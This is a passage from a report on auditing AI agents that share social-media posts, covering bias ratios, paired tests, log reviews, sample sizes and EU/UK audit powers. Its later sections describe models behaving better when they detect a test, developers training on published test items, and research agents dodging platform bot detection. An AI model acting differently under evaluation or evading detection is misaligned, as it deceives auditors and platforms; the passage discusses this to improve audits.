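The agent still prefers calmer posts, but less strongly than she did. A ratio of 1 would mean that it had kept her balance.

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio of 1.5 runs from about 0.7 to 3.4, so the agent might favour calm posts more than the nurse does. Most of the uncertainty comes from her own 30 shares, and more data on the agent wouldn't remove it. Pooling 100 similar users would narrow the interval to roughly 1.4 to 1.6. The ratio therefore works better for judging a product than for judging one person's agent.

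A low ratio can also hide a bad outcome. In the earlier example, the nurse's agent shared seven outraged posts a week, while she had shared about two. But outrage made up a smaller proportion of the agent's posts than of hers, so its ratio would be only about 0.3 if both chose from the same mix of posts. An auditor should report the weekly number of outraged posts along with the ratio.

The calmer posts should match the divisive ones in subject, source, age and how well other sources confirm them. A match for Item B might be a court report of a similar assault that doesn't mention where the man lives. Popularity is harder to handle, because if the agent picks whatever gets the most replies, and divisive posts get more replies, then comparing only equally popular posts would hide the behaviour the auditor is looking for. It seems best to calculate the ratio both with and without matching on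 popularity.

An audit's conclusion can depend on which factors the auditors control for. Efstratiou and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed raised the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones. This advantage disappeared after they controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Elon Musk, so it was probably not due to the accounts' politics.

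### Paired tests

An auditor can check whether an agent treats political sides alike by giving it many pairs of reports that differ only in the group they name, such as the hostel and church versions of Item B. The auditor records whether the agent shares each version, adds context, asks the user or declines to share it.

Suppose the auditor tests 400 pairs and the agent treats both versions alike in 370. In the other 30, it shares only the hostel version 22 times and only the church version 8 times. A fair agent would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.6% of the time, so the auditor has good reason to suspect bias.

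The policy's fact-check can spoil this test. An agent that looks for a court record won't find one for an invented crime, so it may hold back both versions and appear perfectly fair. The auditor needs a closed test environment with invented court records and matching newspapers. Pairs of real cases avoid this problem, but no two cases match exactly.

Researchers already run paired tests on what models write. In a method from Anthropic, a model gets matching requests to argue for and against something, and a second model judges whether it helped both sides equally. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) used a similar procedure to grade 12,318 pairs of texts from 11 models, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. The judge rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, 60% to 75% were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. Uneven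 pairs favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. "For" meant supporting whatever the prompt named, such as "environmental policies", so it doesn't always correspond to left or right.

Amayuelas and colleagues also had the models write neutral passages, and measured where these fell between each model's own arguments for and against. Differences among passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language made up 88% of all the variation, mostly because the requests were worded differently. An auditor who tests only one wording of Item B will therefore learn little. An agent that passes in English could also fail in Greek, because the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the remaining, systematic variation as the choice of model did, although the particular translations may account for some of this.

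OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political perspectives ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models, and strongly charged liberal questions reduced models' objectivity the most. But OpenAI left out web search because separate systems choose the sources. A sharing agent's main task is choosing sources, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that the agent shares fairly.

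Fairness may also depend on how much information a model has. *Polistemics* (2026) evaluates how models pass on information about political parties. With good information, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps between parties grew when information was missing, vague or contradictory. The average gap between the best- and worst-scoring party was 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. An audit should therefore include both well-documented and half-confirmed stories.

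A paired test of sharing is easier to grade than these writing tests. The grader only has to check whether the agent shared each report, not judge whether two essays are equally helpful.

### Log reviews

In a log review, the auditor reads what the agent saw, did and declined to do for a real user. A good model for such a log comes from an audit of X's feed, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 1,120 AI-driven accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the American presidential election. They wrote 14 personas based on census and survey data and gave each one 80 accounts. For three quarters of the accounts, they changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer, but kept the persona's behaviour the same.

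Each account was scheduled to browse eight times a day, split equally between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. GPT-4o read each post and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers logged each post, its author, its reaction counts, and the model's action and reasoning, even when the model ignored the post. They collected more than 200,000 views of posts.

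Their own amplification ratio, which they credit to earlier research on Twitter, compares the two feeds instead of an agent and its user.

| Content | Share of "Following" feed | Relative change in "For You" feed | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
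| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

A post counted as polarising if it set groups against each other in a moral conflict, which is close to what "divisive" means here. In a hundred posts, the ranked feed would contain about 18 or 19 of these instead of 14. There were also differences between users that the averages didn't show. The ranked feed contained 80% more toxic content for left-leaning personas, but there was no significant change for right-leaning ones. Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location had little effect on average, although the effects varied between personas.

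Morosini and colleagues studied new accounts in an unusually political month and used a prompt that encouraged the agents to react to at least one post in five, so the exact figures may not apply to the nurse. The audit also tested the feed rather than the agents, which couldn't repost anything. But it shows why an auditor needs a record of what the agent saw. If the feed contains a third more polarising posts, an agent that picks at random will share a third more of them too. The agent's share rates correct for this because they count only posts it saw.

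The log for the nurse's agent would also need to include her instructions at the time, the hostility scores, the context checks and the model version. It should cover every post in the feed, including those the agent never considered. The separate program that enforces the rules should write the log, so the model can't leave anything out. The model's stated reasons can help an auditor find mistakes, but they may not be what caused its choice.

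The auditor could then take a sample of posts that the policy required the agent to hold back. Even if the agent held back all 300 posts in a sample, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300). The auditor should score the posts independently of the agent, because an agent that wrongly gave Item B a 1 would appear to have followed the rules.

An auditor reviewing logs should also calculate the rate of bias for political posts alone, because a rate across all output depends on how often politics comes up. OpenAI applied its bias test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. It attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. An agent that handles news all day will face contentious material much more often.

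### Field trials and sample sizes

An auditor can run a field trial that randomly assigns consenting users to different policies and compares what their agents share. This is needed because logs can't show what would have happened under a different policy. Efstratiou and colleagues mention an experiment of this kind in which Twitter randomised about 2 million users to study its ranked feed. An independent auditor would have to work on a smaller scale. For *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers recruited Twitter users who installed special software, and first collected a baseline of their timelines. Collecting a similar baseline before users delegate to agents would supply the user's half of the amplification ratio.

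Suppose an auditor wants to tell a 10% share rate for divisive posts from a 13% rate. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of posts needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. An agent could process all 3,540 posts quickly, but a person spending 30 seconds rating each one would need about 30 hours.

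The formula assumes independent decisions, but decisions made for the same user tend to be similar. If each user contributes 20 posts and the correlation between them is 0.05, the auditor needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many posts, or about 3,450 per group from roughly 173 users.

Smaller differences require much larger samples. In the earlier example of a political lean, agents shared 5% of the stories that embarrass one party and 4% of those that embarrass the other. An auditor would need about 6,700 stories per party to detect that difference. A million accounts wouldn't help much if they all ran the same model and saw the same 40 stories, because the auditor would still have tested only 40 stories.

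A trial also affects followers who never agreed to take part. Morosini and colleagues kept their agents from posting partly to limit the effect on other users, but a trial of sharing requires agents to post. Testing policies on simulated users first is cheaper and safer. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) recommends this for narrowing down the options before expensive field tests, but warns that it can't replace experiments on people. The auditor should also vary how the simulated users are described. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, researchers changed only the personas and kept the feed, available actions and news stories the same, so that they could attribute any difference in the results to the descriptions.

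### Can platforms tell which accounts agents run?

A platform can't give an auditor a list of delegated accounts unless it can identify them. In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues tested detection on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. They created the test accounts by hand, then had a program log in through a browser and publish material made with OpenAI's models.

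The bot eventually posted on all eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before the fourth succeeded, and the suspensions also cut off the linked Threads accounts. The researchers checked the posts about every two weeks until the end of July 2024 and found that none of the platforms had acted against the posts.

This was an easy test to pass, because nearly every post contained only the word "test" and the bot didn't interact with anyone. Platforms have also added checks since then. But the nurse's agent would be harder to detect than these bots, because it shares an established account with a real person. Morosini and colleagues' accounts did interact with posts, and they avoided detection partly by pausing as a human would and using internet addresses that matched their supposed locations. An audit that relies on the platform to find delegated accounts will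 probably miss many agents that work through a browser.

### What could make an audit misleading?

A full log contains the nurse's messages and her friends' posts as well as her agent's decisions. The auditor could analyse it on a secure computer and take away only totals. This protects people's privacy, but makes it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work.

Audit results can also go out of date within months. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents built on three model families from August 2025, then tested their successors in December. An auditor of sharing agents should repeat the tests after each major update and state which version the results apply to. The auditor should also keep some test posts secret, because a developer could train its model to handle the published ones.

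An agent may also behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software recognised an emissions test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's sensitivity to evaluation by training it on political questions with labels that describe how someone will judge the answer. The researchers expect the label "UNBIASED" to produce more even-handed answers later. If labels can have this effect, other signs that somebody is watching might too. The auditor can check for this by replaying posts from real logs in the test environment. If the agent held back Item B in the test but shared it for a real user with the same instructions and history, the test results aren't reliable.

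Auditors also lack an agreed judge of divisiveness. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same pairs to three AI judges, the proportion rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. A regulator that required 90% could pass or fail the same models depending on which judge it chose. But the judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured, so comparisons are more trustworthy than absolute scores.

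A poor judge can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of the posts in each category of the nurse's example belong in the other. The measured ratio would then be

(6.4% ÷ 7.6%) ÷ (1.2% ÷ 1.8%) ≈ 1.26

instead of 1.5. The auditor could reduce this problem by having people with different politics label a sample, and by publishing the labels so that others can dispute them.

### Who could compel an audit?

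The EU's Digital Services Act contains the strongest powers. It requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaches.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers get publicly available data from platforms. "Vetted" researchers can also request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. To be vetted, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, need the data and can protect it. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, but commercial concerns don't automatically justify a refusal.

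The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists data that could be very useful for this kind of audit, including individual users' histories of what they saw and how they engaged with it, and the results of platforms' own experiments. A researcher could use the histories to calculate how readily people shared divisive posts before they delegated their accounts to agents.

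Getting the data is slow. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them. In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access to data and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

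Article 40 also covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. The Commission added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine partly because the Act has no category for very large AI services. It is unclear whether this designation covers an agent that uses an OpenAI model to post on X. An agent that runs on the nurse's laptop may have no designated provider. Researchers could therefore get X's record of what she saw and shared, but perhaps not the agent's record of what it declined to share.

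In Britain, the regulator Ofcom can demand information from platforms under the Online Safety Act. Meta, TikTok and X are challenging its demands, which X called the most burdensome it has had from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). The United States has no general equivalent of Article 40, although a court can order a company to hand over records in a lawsuit.

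An auditor can also get data without legal compulsion by asking users for it. European data protection law entitles the nurse to a copy of the personal data that X holds about her, and she could give it to an auditor along with her agent's log. A few hundred volunteers would be enough for some of the tests above. But volunteers may supervise their agents more carefully than other users do, so the results could make the agents look more restrained than they usually are.
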